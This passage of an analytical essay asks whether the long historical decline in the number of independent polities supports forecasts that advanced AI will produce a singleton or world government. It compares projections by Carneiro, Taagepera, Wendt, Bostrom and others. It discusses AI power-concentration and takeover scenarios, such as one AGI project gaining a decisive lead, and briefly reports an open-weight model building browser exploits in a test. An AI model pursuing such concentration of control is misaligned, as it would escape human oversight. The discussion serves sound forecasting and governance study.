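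A decisive lead depends on the gap between the first AI project and the second, which none of these figures measures. Among the top closed companies, that gap seems to be very small, though it could be larger than outsiders can see because, as Raschka notes, the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lags also exist at a time when the leaders sell access to their best systems and other developers can learn from them. A leader that stopped selling access and kept its discoveries secret might pull away, and published scores would be unlikely to show it.

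How much a lag of three or seven months matters depends on how fast capability doubles, but even a system that is months behind can do a lot of damage. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backward from security fixes that had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*). A leader would have to plan for retaliation from anyone who had downloaded such a model.

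The gap in hardware is much wider. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest data centers could run the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent (range 3 to 12 percent) of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect the Chinese site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

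Comparing single sites is a poor way to compare two countries, since China could have many medium-sized sites. The gap between the national totals is smaller, but the United States still leads. Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has received 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022, and China about 10 percent. They also report that new capacity doubles every nine months. At that pace, a sevenfold gap equals about two years of growth, though the best Chinese open-weight model is only three months behind. Matching the leader's model is evidently easier than matching its chips. But chips determine how many copies of a model a country can run, so two countries with equally good models could differ sevenfold in how much work those models do.

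The concentration of computing capacity in the United States is a problem for the coalition argument, at least for coalitions of countries. If 72 percent of the capacity is in the United States, all other countries combined have 28 percent, or about two-fifths as much. Other countries do have some leverage that this count leaves out. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips, using Dutch machines, so a coalition that included Taiwan and the Netherlands could cut off the supply of new chips, but it could not stop the chips already running in the United States.

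## What the record of political units shows and where extrapolation leads

The American share of computing capacity measures how concentrated one resource has become over about four years. Anyone who relies on the integration trend needs a measure that covers thousands of years, and several researchers have tried to build one. Their basic unit is the *polity*, a politically independent unit of any size, from a village to an empire. Some count polities, and others measure how much of the world the largest ones hold. Most then extend a curve to the year when only one polity would be left.

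### From half a million polities to 193

In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the number of polities peaked at about half a million around 1500 BC. Most were single villages. Villages kept growing and splitting, but larger polities absorbed them faster than new ones appeared, and by 2005 only 193 polities remained. Carneiro thought this trend would clearly end in the political unification of the world.

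The lecture doesn't fit a curve to these counts. The simplest one assumes that the number has always fallen by the same percentage each year:

1. From 1500 BC to AD 2005 is 3,504 years, since there was no year zero.
2. The number fell by a factor of 500,000 / 193, or about 2,591, which is 11.34 halvings.
3. One halving therefore took 3,504 / 11.34, or about 309 years.
4. Going from 193 to 1 takes another 7.59 halvings, or about 2,346 years.
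5. The count reaches one in 2005 + 2,346, or around AD 4350.

Carneiro himself projected a single polity much earlier, around AD 2300, according to the political scientist Rein Taagepera's *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997). Taagepera also reports that Carneiro published similar estimates in 1978, with a peak of 600,000 polities around 1000 BC. To fall from 193 to one by 2300, the number of polities would have to halve every 39 years, about eight times as fast as it has on average since 1500 BC.

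Carneiro thought the process was speeding up. In *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), he wrote that villages began to combine around 5000 BC and that the process then became "progressively faster". By 2005 he was less definite about when a world state would form. In an interview published with the lecture, he called the trend toward one irresistible, but said that a world state, if it happens, would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands". People who accept nearly the same counts can therefore disagree by two thousand years, depending on whether they think the rate of decline is constant or rising.

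### Giving large polities more weight

A plain count treats Nauru and India as equals. Taagepera used the *effective number* of polities instead, a measure that political scientists also use for the parties in a parliament. To calculate it, square each polity's share of the world, add up the squares, and divide one by the total:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Suppose four polities hold 45, 29, 21 and 5 percent of the world. The squares of these shares add up to 0.333, so the effective number is 3, and the world is about as concentrated as one with three equal polities. Small polities hardly affect the result, which is useful because historians know very little about the small polities of the distant past.

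Taagepera measured areas on the maps in historical atlases and calculated the effective number twice, once by land area and once by population. Over 5,000 years, it fell from close to a million to 24 by area, and from about a thousand to 15 by population. He fitted a constant rate of decline to each series, with *t* as the year AD:

- **By area:** N = 1300 × e^(−0.0019*t*), which reaches one around AD 3800.
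- **By population:** N = 31 × e^(−0.0008*t*), which reaches one around AD 4300.

The two dates should be the same, because a state that held all the land would also hold all the people. Taagepera found two very similar curves that meet this condition and reach one around AD 4000. The real numbers have differed from the area curve by up to a factor of ten in either direction. The lower edge of that range reaches one around AD 2600, so he thought it highly unlikely that a world state would form within six centuries, even briefly.

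The population curve fits less well, which weakens the forecast. The effective number of political units by population had fallen to about 5 by AD 100. It was about 5 again after 1800 but had risen to 15 by 1995, compared with 6 on the curve. Taagepera describes the number as essentially stationary since AD 100. If integration means how many people live under one government, nearly all of the decline was over by the time of the Roman Empire, and the curve keeps falling after that only because of the earlier drop.

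The decline by area lasted much longer, partly because empires took over land where few people lived. Much of the Mongol expansion was across steppe, and the British Empire broke the record for size partly by including the Australian desert and the Canadian tundra. Taagepera points out that states have now divided up all such land outside Antarctica. Any new record would require taking land from another state.

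### Other projections

Taagepera credits the method of measuring empires on historical maps to Hornell Hart, who graphed the record sizes of land empires in 1945. He mentions no date for a world state from Hart but reports two from later researchers. In 1967 the anthropologist Raoul Naroll put the chance of a world state by 2200 at 50 percent, assuming among other things that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union then was. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and Russia, which is still the largest state, has about three-quarters of its area. In 1973 Marano assumed that the area of the largest empire grows exponentially and found that it would cover all the Earth's dry land by AD 3500.

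The choice of curve matters here too. In 1978, Taagepera fitted the same quantity, the area of the largest polity, with a logistic curve, which flattens as it approaches a ceiling. He set the ceiling at Earth's total land area. The curve approached it so slowly that he expected no stable empire of nearly worldwide size for at least a thousand years.

In *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004) studied how politically integrated societies were, regardless of how many there were. Using 289 archaeological cases covering 12,000 years, they found that integration had risen along a quadratic curve and concluded that a world state would probably have appeared by AD 5000. They acknowledged possible problems of method and theory, and their subtitle calls the paper an exercise in "archaeomancy", or fortune-telling from archaeology. None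 of the 289 cases was a world state, so the forecast extends the curve to a level of integration that no case had reached.

The newest projections are in *More People, Fewer States*, a 2024 book by Taagepera and Miroslav Nemčok. One chapter, *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, updates the effective numbers. Another, *How Top States Have Become Larger*, tracks the top state's share of the world's land and people, and adds that a single world state is highly unlikely much before AD 3000. Both chapters warn that projections are not predictions.

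| Projection | What it follows | Curve | Date of a single polity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Sizes of past empires | Not reported | 50 percent chance by 2200 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | Exponential | 3500 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of polities | Not reported | About 2300 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number, by area and by population | Exponential | 3800 and 4300; combined, about 4000 |
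| Peregrine and colleagues, 2004 | Political integration in 289 archaeological cases | Quadratic | By 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number, by area and by population | Exponential | About 3700 and 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Top state's share of land and of people | Exponential | About 4400 and 5300 |

Graber (2015), in *Is Political Evolution Over?*, asks why the average population of nations grew only modestly in the twentieth century, despite two world wars and rapid population growth. One possibility is that unification will resume later, by force. The other is that it continued in a new form, as nations gave up some autonomy to join the League of Nations and then the United Nations. Graber found that population density explained about 75 percent of the variation in this "voluntary federation". But the analysis has only 11 data points, one per decade, and two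 quantities that both change steadily over a century will usually correlate strongly.

### How the date moves

The worked example above depends heavily on its starting count. The table repeats the calculation with other starting estimates, always ending at 193 polities in 2005. The second row uses 50,000 as a stand-in for the "tens of thousands" of tribes and states that Taagepera and Nemčok, in *More People and Yet Fewer States*, give for 5,000 years ago.

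| First count | Count reaches one |
|---|---|
| 200,000 in 9000 BC (Carneiro's upper limit, 1978) | About AD 10,300 |
| 50,000 in 3000 BC | About AD 6700 |
| 500,000 in 1500 BC (Carneiro, 2005) | About AD 4350 |
| 600,000 in 1000 BC (Carneiro, 1978) | About AD 3970 |

Carneiro's count of polities starts at its highest point, so it can only go down from there. By his 1978 estimates, the number of polities had at least tripled over the eight thousand years before that point, as population grew and villages split. A count of polities therefore depends on both the world's population and how many people live in each polity.

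The largest polity's share of world population avoids this problem, but it gives even less stable dates. Around 3000 BC, Egypt had roughly 1 million of the world's 14 million people, or one-fourteenth. India now has about one-sixth. If the share keeps growing at the same average rate, it reaches 100 percent around AD 12,700. If the calculation uses data only up to 1800, when China had 37 percent, the date is about AD 4700.

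The number of states has also risen since 1945, when the United Nations had 51 members. It now has 193. If 51 is used as a rough count of states in 1945 (it leaves out Germany, Japan and several neutral countries), the constant-rate calculation gives a single polity around AD 3420. Using the count from sixty years later gives AD 4350, more than 900 years further away. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* argues that decolonization has only masked the trend, which still shows in the growing size of the leading powers, from the Dutch to the British to the Americans. But this changes the measure, since a leading power doesn't govern the states it leads. In a note on the 2024 book, the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch writes that it lacks a discussion of the norm against taking territory, which has spread since 1945. He points out that no large state has grown substantially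 since then, apart from a few mergers, and thinks further splits are more likely than large expansions.

Earlier reversals lasted longer than the current one has so far. Turchin and Gavrilets (2009), in *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies*, describe how France broke up after Charlemagne's empire collapsed. Historians count at least 29 independent polities there by the end of the ninth century and 55 a century later, and the French kings took centuries to reunite the country. In the late 1100s, the world's largest empire was about half the size of the Persian empire seventeen centuries earlier.

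These cases show that eighty years of fragmentation can't refute the trend, but also that the trend would be hard to refute with any evidence. Taagepera's range extends to ten times the value of his area curve, so the effective number could stay at 24 until about AD 3300 and still be within that range.

### What one history can support

States arose separately in places such as Egypt, Peru and Mexico, so researchers can compare several cases of villages developing into states, but they have no case of many states becoming a single world state. The points on Taagepera's area curve also aren't independent of each other, since the empires of 1300 grew out of those of 1200. The curve's close fit is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

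The early figures are also very rough. In 1997 Taagepera started from an effective number close to a million, based on a guess that an average group controlled about 100 square kilometers. Taagepera and Nemčok's "tens of thousands" is at least ten times lower.

Nobody can tell from figures this rough whether the number of polities is falling to one or leveling off above that. A curve that levels off at 150 can pass through both of Carneiro's counts, 500,000 and 193, just as the constant-rate curve does. It gives about 9,000 polities in AD 1 and about 320 in 1500, compared with 17,000 and 600 for the constant-rate curve. The constant-rate curve reaches a single polity around AD 4350 and the other never does, but at these two earlier dates they differ by a factor of only about two, which is much less than the uncertainty in the ancient figures.

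Taagepera's own remarks about the present fit a plateau fairly well. He thought growth by absorbing empty land was over and large-scale fragmentation was unlikely. Even if Russia lost its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, and Tibet, Kashmir and the Sikh region became independent, the effective number by area would stay below 30.

A single polity also wouldn't necessarily be a singleton, because a singleton has to be able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. Taagepera found that the median large polity spent 130 years at more than half its peak size, and that this figure hasn't changed in 5,000 years, even though polities have become much larger. If a world state were like its predecessors in this respect, it would eventually break up too.

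The curves also can't usefully include the international bodies at the end of Bostrom's list. Turchin and Gavrilets found that historical empires added roughly one administrative level for each tenfold increase in population. Each level could usually compel the one below it, as a French bailiff could give orders to the officials under him. The United Nations mostly can't do this to its members. If it counted as a polity, nearly the whole world would have belonged to one polity for decades, leaving no trend to extrapolate.

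### Bostrom's warning about past success

Bostrom appeals to the integration trend in a 2004 paper, but he begins that paper by criticizing a similar inference. He rejects what he calls the Panglossian view, that past progress gives good grounds for expecting evolution to keep leading in desirable directions. The progress he describes includes growth in "coordinated goal-directed organization", and so includes political integration. He cites Wright's *Nonzero* both for that progress and, later, for the integration trend.

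Bostrom's first objection is that the past may have been luck. Suppose life went extinct on 99.9 percent of the planets where it emerged, before intelligent observers evolved. Observers on the remaining planets would still see an unbroken record of success. They would see the same record whether the odds had been good or terrible, so they can't infer the odds from it. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect.

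The objection applies only partly to political integration, because observers could exist without a highly integrated world. Aristotle and his students are said to have collected the constitutions of 158 states, most of them Greek cities. If polities had stayed that small, scholars could still be counting them today. The fall from half a million polities to 193 is therefore better evidence of a real tendency than humanity's survival is evidence that its odds of surviving were good.

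The argument from history also depends on the premise that no catastrophe will end the process first, and the selection effect applies in full to this premise. Nobody would be left to record a war between growing states that killed everyone, so the absence of such a war from history is only weak evidence about how likely one is.

Bostrom's second objection is that even if past progress was nearly inevitable, nothing guarantees that it will continue. This applies equally to the trend toward political integration, and Bostrom allows for it by writing that a singleton is the logical culmination "if this trend continues". That conditional claim would still be true if the trend had ended in 1945. It is enough for his 2004 paper, where he argues that only a singleton could control evolution and doesn't need to show that one is likely.

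Bostrom leaves out the "if" in the 2006 note and uses the extrapolation to support his opinion that a singleton is more likely than not. This requires some probability that the trend will continue, which the counts of political units can't provide.

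## Whether the causes of past unification apply to the last step

Any estimate of how likely the trend toward fewer polities is to continue has to be based on its causes. If they weaken, the number of polities could stop falling at five, or at two. One possible cause is that coordination within organizations has become easier, and AI might strengthen this cause. Historians and political scientists more often point to war, the need to solve shared problems, and people's desire for recognition.

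### War

Carneiro argued that villages gave up their independence to the first states only under force. A village that lost a war in the Amazon basin could move deeper into the forest. In the narrow valleys of coastal Peru, between desert, mountains and sea, the losers had to submit because they had nowhere to go. Carneiro called this circumscription. Herbert Barry, in *Political Integration without Warfare*, agrees that rule over several communities usually begins with conquest or the threat of it. He adds that independent communities sometimes unite because a nearby government threatens to subjugate them. Circumscription would be complete at the last step, since people who lost a war for the whole Earth would have nowhere to go.

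Turchin and Gavrilets explain why war favors larger polities. In their computer simulation, villages on a grid attack their weakest neighbors, collect tribute from those they conquer, and break away when they expect to be able to fend off their rulers. When war was rare, polities with two or three levels of authority kept forming and falling apart. When war was intense, polities with six or more levels arose and sometimes conquered large parts of the map, though these also split occasionally.

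They modeled the fighting with a form of the Lanchester equations, a standard model of losses in combat. In the quadratic version, if two equally skilled armies fight to the end, the winner's remaining strength is the square root of the difference between the squares of their starting strengths. An army of 20 that fights an army of 10 destroys it and has about 17 left, so it can soon attack the next neighbor. But if two armies of 20 fight, both are destroyed.

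War can reduce many polities to a few and then fail to unite those that remain. When hundreds of polities border one another, a strong one usually has a weak neighbor. When three or four remain, each has survived many wars, and even the weakest may be too strong to attack without heavy losses. Nuclear weapons make conquest much harder, because they let a weak state do terrible damage to a strong one. North Korea has a tiny fraction of America's wealth, but its warheads make invading it extremely dangerous.

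Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, argues that rival states keep making weapons more destructive, so a state must be larger and larger to protect its people. He grants, though, that states may prefer a nuclear stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in an ethics journal, replies that a stand-off can't be trusted forever, because a warning system could fail or a leader could panic. If the chance of failure were 0.5 percent a year, the chance of at least one failure in 500 years would be about 92 percent. This risk is a good reason to want a world government but a much weaker reason to expect one, because the failure might kill the people who would have built it.

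### A winner without rivals

In Turchin and Gavrilets's theory, people have cooperated on ever larger scales to compete with outsiders. More than 90 percent of the 65 largest empires before 1800 arose in or next to the dry belt from the Sahara to the Gobi, where farmers and nomads fought especially brutal wars. A global state would have no outsiders, so Turchin and Gavrilets conclude that a stable one is unlikely unless humanity finds some other basis for cooperating on that scale. They would expect any global state that did arise to split quickly.

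Four years earlier, Turchin (2005) had been more optimistic, writing in a research proposal that the growth of states would "probably eventually" lead to a single world state. *Upward Sweeps in The Historical Evolution* (2005), a conference paper, makes the same forecast in the same words. Its reason is that political integration has changed, as new institutions have made it easier for regions to cooperate. If institutions can unite regions as outside enemies once did, the objection about outsiders fails.

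Turchin and Gavrilets use the European Union to test this. They think the Soviet threat kept its members from quarreling, and that integration stalled after the Iron Curtain fell in 1989. They also blame the decision to add many new members without adding a new layer of authority. The evidence since their paper is more mixed. Britain left the union, but in 2020 the remaining members agreed to borrow hundreds of billions of euros together in response to a pandemic, though no military threat pushed them to. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they also cooperated more closely on defense, as the theory predicts.

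Wendt considers the same objection and suggests that a world state could define itself against its own past, much as Germany now defines itself partly against the Nazi state. This might work for a while, but the past poses no military threat, and Germany also has neighbors to compare itself with.

Having no foreign enemy could also be an advantage for a world government. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that governments use foreign threats to justify heavy taxes, conscription and repression, and that a world government could not plausibly do this. It would have fewer excuses for tyranny, but also one fewer way to keep its people together. A world government whose soldiers and officials were loyal AI copies might not need an enemy to stay united. In that case, the reason to expect it to last would be AI rather than the history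 of empires.

### Demand for coordination

The great powers tried to organize their common security after the wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. Each time they stopped short of creating an authority above themselves, though the need was obvious. The League of Nations generally needed unanimous votes to act. The United States never joined it, and Japan and Germany announced their withdrawal in 1933. The United Nations has lasted much longer, partly because of the veto that protects its strongest members.

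After 1945, Albert Einstein and other prominent figures in the United States called for an immediate world state to prevent a nuclear war. In 1950, a Senate subcommittee was still considering motions in favor of world federalism. But neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would trust a world government while the other had atomic bombs or could soon build them. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* reports that around 1960 Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, leading American thinkers on foreign policy, concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but neither could say how to create one.

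Wendt explains the difficulty with an argument from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. Thomas Hobbes gave people a reason to obey a state that already exists, since life without one would be worse. That reason doesn't help them create a state, because whoever disarms first is exposed until the others follow. Suppose two powers would each gain 10 from a common authority, but either would lose 100 if it disarmed and the other cheated. Each should refuse unless it is at least 91 percent sure the other will comply. A greater need for coordination raises the gain, but if that need comes from more destructive weapons, the possible loss rises too.

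It is also unclear whether the demand for a single authority grows as the number of polities falls. Today's 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, so a common body saves them a lot of separate negotiation. Four powers form only six pairs and could settle most matters directly. On the other hand, four huge powers would be harder to discipline than 193 states of very different sizes, so they might need an enforcer more. Shared problems are a reason to expect the last few polities to cooperate, but that cooperation could take the form of either treaties or a government.

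### The struggle for recognition

In Wendt's theory, both individuals and groups want to be recognized as equals, and they can want this more than safety. Unequal recognition is unstable because those denied equality keep struggling for it, and respect from someone you regard as a slave is worth little. Equal recognition also creates a shared identity, since each party's status depends on the other.

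He derives five stages from this desire and increasingly destructive war. They are logical steps, and history may skip some or move backward for a time.

| Stage | What states accept | Why it doesn't last, according to Wendt |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing; other states are enemies without rights | Conquered peoples rebel, or equals wear each other out |
| Society of states | One another's sovereignty | Limited wars still kill people, at a rising cost |
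| World society | Settling disputes without violence | Nobody has to help the victim of a rogue state |
| Collective security | Defending any member that is attacked | Members can still leave, rearm and withdraw recognition |
| World state | A common authority over organized force | It does last, unless a shock from outside breaks it |

The fourth step, from collective security to a world state, matters most here. Wendt gives three reasons for expecting states to take it. Memories of war would make going back unattractive. States that already defend one another would find it hard to justify refusing to make that duty binding. The struggle for recognition would also continue until someone could enforce recognition. He considers the great powers the main obstacle, since they have the most to lose. But he expects weaker states to acquire more destructive weapons, or to unite into new great powers,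 until the holdouts find sovereignty too dangerous.

The weakest of these claims is that people will never be satisfied with recognition that nobody enforces. Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905, and the two countries have been at peace since. Neither people seems to feel that its status is insecure without a common government. The Norwegians' struggle for recognition led them to leave a larger political unit, and they seem content with the result.

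Wendt argues that decolonization supports his theory, because peoples have to win recognition separately before they can join a larger unit as equals. This could be true, but if mergers and breakups both count in favor of the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it, except perhaps a very long period in which recognized states lived together peacefully and felt no need to merge.

In 2003 Wendt guessed that a world state would emerge within "100–200(?) years", and said that his argument didn't depend on this guess. He gives the same range in a published talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (Wendt 2015), where he says that trends such as the fall in the number of polities suggest a direction but don't show that the outcome is inevitable. He also considers whether consolidation might stop at two states that balance each other forever. He finds this implausible but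 doesn't explain why, though the scenario is close to the nuclear stand-off whose appeal he had conceded in 2003.

The talk adds a moral argument. Wendt thinks citizens in a world of liberal democracies could not consistently hold both that everyone has a right to life and that their own government may kill foreigners without being accountable to them. The contradiction would keep the system unstable until states gave up that power. Countries can live with such contradictions for a long time, however. The United States declared in 1776 that all men are created equal but did not abolish slavery until 1865, after a civil war.

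### Shannon's objection

Wendt's argument is teleological, meaning it explains a process partly by the end toward which it tends. For example, a puppy doesn't aim to become a dog, but it will become one unless illness or death prevents it. Wendt thinks the system of states tends toward a world state in the same way, and that people can choose how it gets there but not, in the long run, whether it does.

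Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt's argument for an inevitable world state leaves too little room for human choice. Wendt is a founder of constructivism, the school of international relations that traces what states want to shared ideas, which people can change. Shannon argues that a constructivist should therefore call a world state possible but not inevitable, since history can move backward as well as forward.

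In a reply published alongside the objection, summarized in Shannon and Wendt (2005), Wendt argues that teleological thinking makes people aware of how their daily actions help or hinder the final outcome. He says it also gives them hope for a world state and the belief that collectives, like individuals, can decide their own fate. This shows that people can believe in a final outcome and still act. It doesn't answer Shannon, because a collective that can decide its own fate can decide to remain separate from the others.

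Forecasting can work even when people choose freely. Nobody knows which drivers will crash next year, but insurers predict the total fairly well, because unusual choices average out among millions of people. This averaging also helps a forecaster when there are thousands of polities, since one chief's refusal hardly affects the total, but it helps much less when there are three. If one of three nuclear powers refuses to join, there is no world state, and its decision may depend on a single leader or election. Shannon's objection is therefore strongest at the last step.

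### Three theories and one forecast

In their working paper *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) reach a conclusion similar to Wendt's with a broader argument. They consider whether the risk of human extinction, which they think is unusually high now, will fall for good if humanity survives the next few centuries. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of extinction or permanent collapse at one in six this century. If the chance stayed that high in every century, the total over a thousand years would be 84 percent. Jebari and Adler argue that the risk will fall because a world system of governance will probably emerge. By this they mean global institutions that greatly reduce war, settle disputes with accepted authority, and make cooperation much easier.

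They draw on three schools of international relations:

- **Realism** emphasizes security and power. Some realists concluded after 1945 that nuclear weapons had made separate states unable to protect their people.
- **Constructivism** supplies Wendt's struggle for recognition.
- **Liberalism** emphasizes trade, institutions and democracy. Trade makes war costlier, institutions make agreements easier to reach and keep, and democracies rarely fight one another, so each should strengthen the others.

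The rival theories predict different outcomes, which makes their agreement less impressive. Deudney, the main realist in the paper, argues that states need common control of nuclear weapons, but according to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, he doesn't think they will inevitably create it. The liberal account ends in a union of states that still exist separately. Jebari and Adler say they don't know which version will emerge, and they treat the versions as equivalent because each would reduce the risk of extinction. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a forecast of a singleton has to distinguish between them.

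They expect the system within a few centuries, if it emerges at all. They extrapolate from the growth of international institutions and trade, because the theories give no dates apart from Wendt's guess. Imports and exports together rose from about 25 percent of world output in 1972 to 63 percent in 2022, but had already reached about 61 percent by 2008. Institutions have grown too, but the International Criminal Court, one of their examples, does not include the United States, China, Russia or India.

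### Oceans and institutions

Jebari and Adler also answer Mearsheimer, a realist who thinks that oceans protect great powers from conquest. He doesn't expect states to form a world authority by agreement either. He argues that states which value their survival won't submit to institutions, because institutions mostly serve their strongest members.

On conquest, they reply that oceans matter less than they used to. The British Empire came closest to global dominance but could not control distant great powers, whereas a future power would have nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyberweapons. This is true, but new weapons also help defenders. Ukraine, with almost no navy, has used missiles and sea drones to drive much of Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea. Even if oceans were no barrier, nuclear weapons would still protect a great power from invasion.

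They leave aside his point about institutions, noting only that liberals dispute it. That point is the more important objection to their forecast, because most of the routes they describe are peaceful. A state that distrusts a world institution can refuse to join it, no matter how easily armies can cross the sea.

Deudney's proposal might get around some of that distrust. He wants states to restrain one another by reducing their nuclear forces, keeping the parts separate, and slowing down any possible use, because he thinks a world state that held all the weapons would itself be dangerous. Several independent authorities would have to consent before anyone could use the weapons. A state that feared a world government might accept this because it would gain a veto over its rivals' use of nuclear weapons, but it would still need to know that they had no hidden ones.

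### Would any of these be a singleton?

Wendt's world state comes closest to a singleton, since it could prevent its members from leaving. But he allows countries to keep their own armies, which might be able to defeat the center. Eleven American states tried to leave the union in 1860 and 1861, and it took four years of war to bring them back. In his 2015 talk he also leaves taxation to the countries, although Bostrom names control of taxation as one of a singleton's powers. This matters less than the armies, since a world state that controlled all organized force could presumably take over taxation.

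The liberal union would not be a singleton as long as its members could leave. Deudney's arrangement is harder to classify. It would still have several supreme authorities if each power could withdraw and rebuild its arsenal, but if mutual restraint made withdrawal impossible, it might count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad idea of an agency, even with no government at the top. However, it would also need control over more than weapons, and Deudney designed it to keep power divided.

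AI plays almost no part in these arguments. Jebari and Adler list it with pandemics and asteroids as a danger that better governance would reduce, not as a cause of unification. They also worry that rival powers will neglect safety in a race to build it. The technologies that matter in Wendt's account are missiles and nuclear weapons, and one of the most important in Turchin and Gavrilets's is mounted archery.

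## How much each forecast depends on the historical trend

Jebari and Adler expect a world system of governance, and their argument does not rely on AI. Forethought's account of how the first AGI project could become a world government does not mention the growth of states. When a forecast draws on both history and AI, it is harder to judge how much it depends on the historical trend toward integration. One test is to remove that trend from the forecast and see how much of the argument remains.

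Deleting the trend means no longer using the growth of political units as a reason, which is a milder test than assuming the growth never happened. The result describes the argument and doesn't measure how many points its author's estimate would drop.

History can also count against a singleton, because internal conflicts held real empires back. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares the world after AGI to *Civilization*, a video game in which players build rival empires and an early lead tends to snowball. AIs might be free of such internal conflicts.

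But when people play against each other, they team up against the leader, and after many rounds they tend to settle into two, or occasionally three, nearly equal alliances. Millidge expects several AIs that arrive at about the same time to behave similarly. He thinks a singleton is very unlikely "over the medium term" unless one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage.

### What remains without the trend

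| Forecast | Role of the trend | AI mechanism | What survives the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2004 | Reply to doubts based on current politics | None needed; minds that copy themselves make the problem urgent | The whole main argument |
| Bostrom, 2006 | First of several reasons | Decisive lead; better surveillance and communication | The other reasons, and an unknown part of "more likely than not" |
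| Bostrom, 2014, chapter 5 | None | Fast takeoff gives one project a decisive lead | Everything |
| Bostrom, 2014, chapter 11 | Background to the fallback, if several powers remain | Second breakthrough, organizations with shared goals, treaties | All three routes |
| Inevitable rule by one AI | Main premise | AI strengthens the leading states, which hand it more decisions | A reason for strong states to grow, but no inevitability |
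| Forethought, 2026 | None | Control of the first AGI and a large intelligence explosion | Everything |
| Davidson, 2025 | None | Ever faster growth; resources in space | Everything |
| Dai, 2019 | None | Copies of one AGI remove most coordination costs | Everything |
| Millidge, 2026 | None; past empires serve as evidence for coalitions | Self-improvement, which he expects to be too slow | The forecast of several powers, with less support |
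| Jebari and Adler, 2025 | Evidence of direction and timing | None; AI is one of the dangers | Three theories, with hardly any basis for a date |

Five of these ten forecasts don't use the trend. Only the prediction that states will keep merging until a single AI rules the world takes it as the main premise. Without the trend, AI would still be a reason for strong states to grow, but that would not justify calling the outcome "inevitable."

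Bostrom's 2004 paper depends very little on the historical trend, because its claim that only a singleton could control evolution might be true even if a singleton were extremely unlikely. For readers who find a singleton far-fetched, Bostrom mentions not only the trend but also new surveillance technology, deliberate political initiatives and catastrophes that might change people's minds.

The 2006 note is harder to judge. Bostrom lists the trend first, but a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could produce a singleton by itself. Readers can accept his conclusion without the trend if they think such a lead is likely, but probably not if they think it unlikely.

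Dai's argument doesn't depend on the historical trend, but the historical record could still count against it. If easier coordination leads to larger organizations, then printing, railways and the telegraph should have led to larger states. Yet Taagepera's effective number of polities by population shows no lasting fall since AD 100. Dai could reply that these inventions carried orders faster without making officials want what their rulers wanted, and that only AGI would remove differences in values. This reply is reasonable, but it means the record provides almost no evidence for or against Dai's mechanism.

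### What the trend can be used for

The trend's importance depends on how a forecaster uses it. If the trend is the main premise, it has to support the whole conclusion, and seven thousand years of rough figures from a single planet are too weak to do that.

A more modest use of the trend is to answer the objection that a singleton would be unprecedented. Before Egypt became one kingdom around 3000 BC, probably no government had ever ruled a million people. Someone who thought such a government impossible because none had existed would have been wrong. This argument only requires that political units have several times grown larger than any before them. The trend doesn't need to continue, and its cause doesn't need to be known. The argument should persuade someone who thinks a singleton is impossible that it is possible, but a forecaster needs further support to call it likely.

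The trend could also supply a starting probability, which the forecaster then revises in light of other evidence. Suppose one forecaster ignores history and starts at 0.2, while another takes it into account and starts at 0.4. (These numbers, like all the probabilities below, are only illustrations.) If both then learned something that was a hundred times as likely in a world heading for a singleton as in one that wasn't, they would end up at about 0.96 and 0.99, so their different starting points would hardly matter. But the evidence about AI is much weaker than that. If what they learned were only twice as likely, they would end up at about 0.33 and 0.57, and they would still disagree about whether a singleton was more likely than not.

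In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the trend as background to a fallback, which matters only if nobody gains a decisive lead when superintelligence first arrives. The trend can also be evidence for a cause that AI would strengthen. If past units grew because coordination became easier, and AI makes it easier still, then history supports one step of an argument about AI. The first use is easier to quantify.

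### How much the trend adds to the total

*Paths to singleton*, an online outline of how an AI takeoff could end, separates a takeoff that produces a singleton directly from one that leaves several powers, which may last or may later give way to something else. The same division leads to a simple formula. Let L be the chance that somebody gains a decisive lead and uses it to form a singleton. Let q be the chance that a singleton forms in some other way, given that this doesn't happen. The total chance of a singleton is

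P = L + (1 − L)q

The trend mainly affects q, because a sudden technological lead would be just as effective even if states had been shrinking for centuries. Suppose the trend raises q from 0.2 to 0.4.

| L | Total when q is 0.2 | Total when q is 0.4 | What the trend adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.04 |

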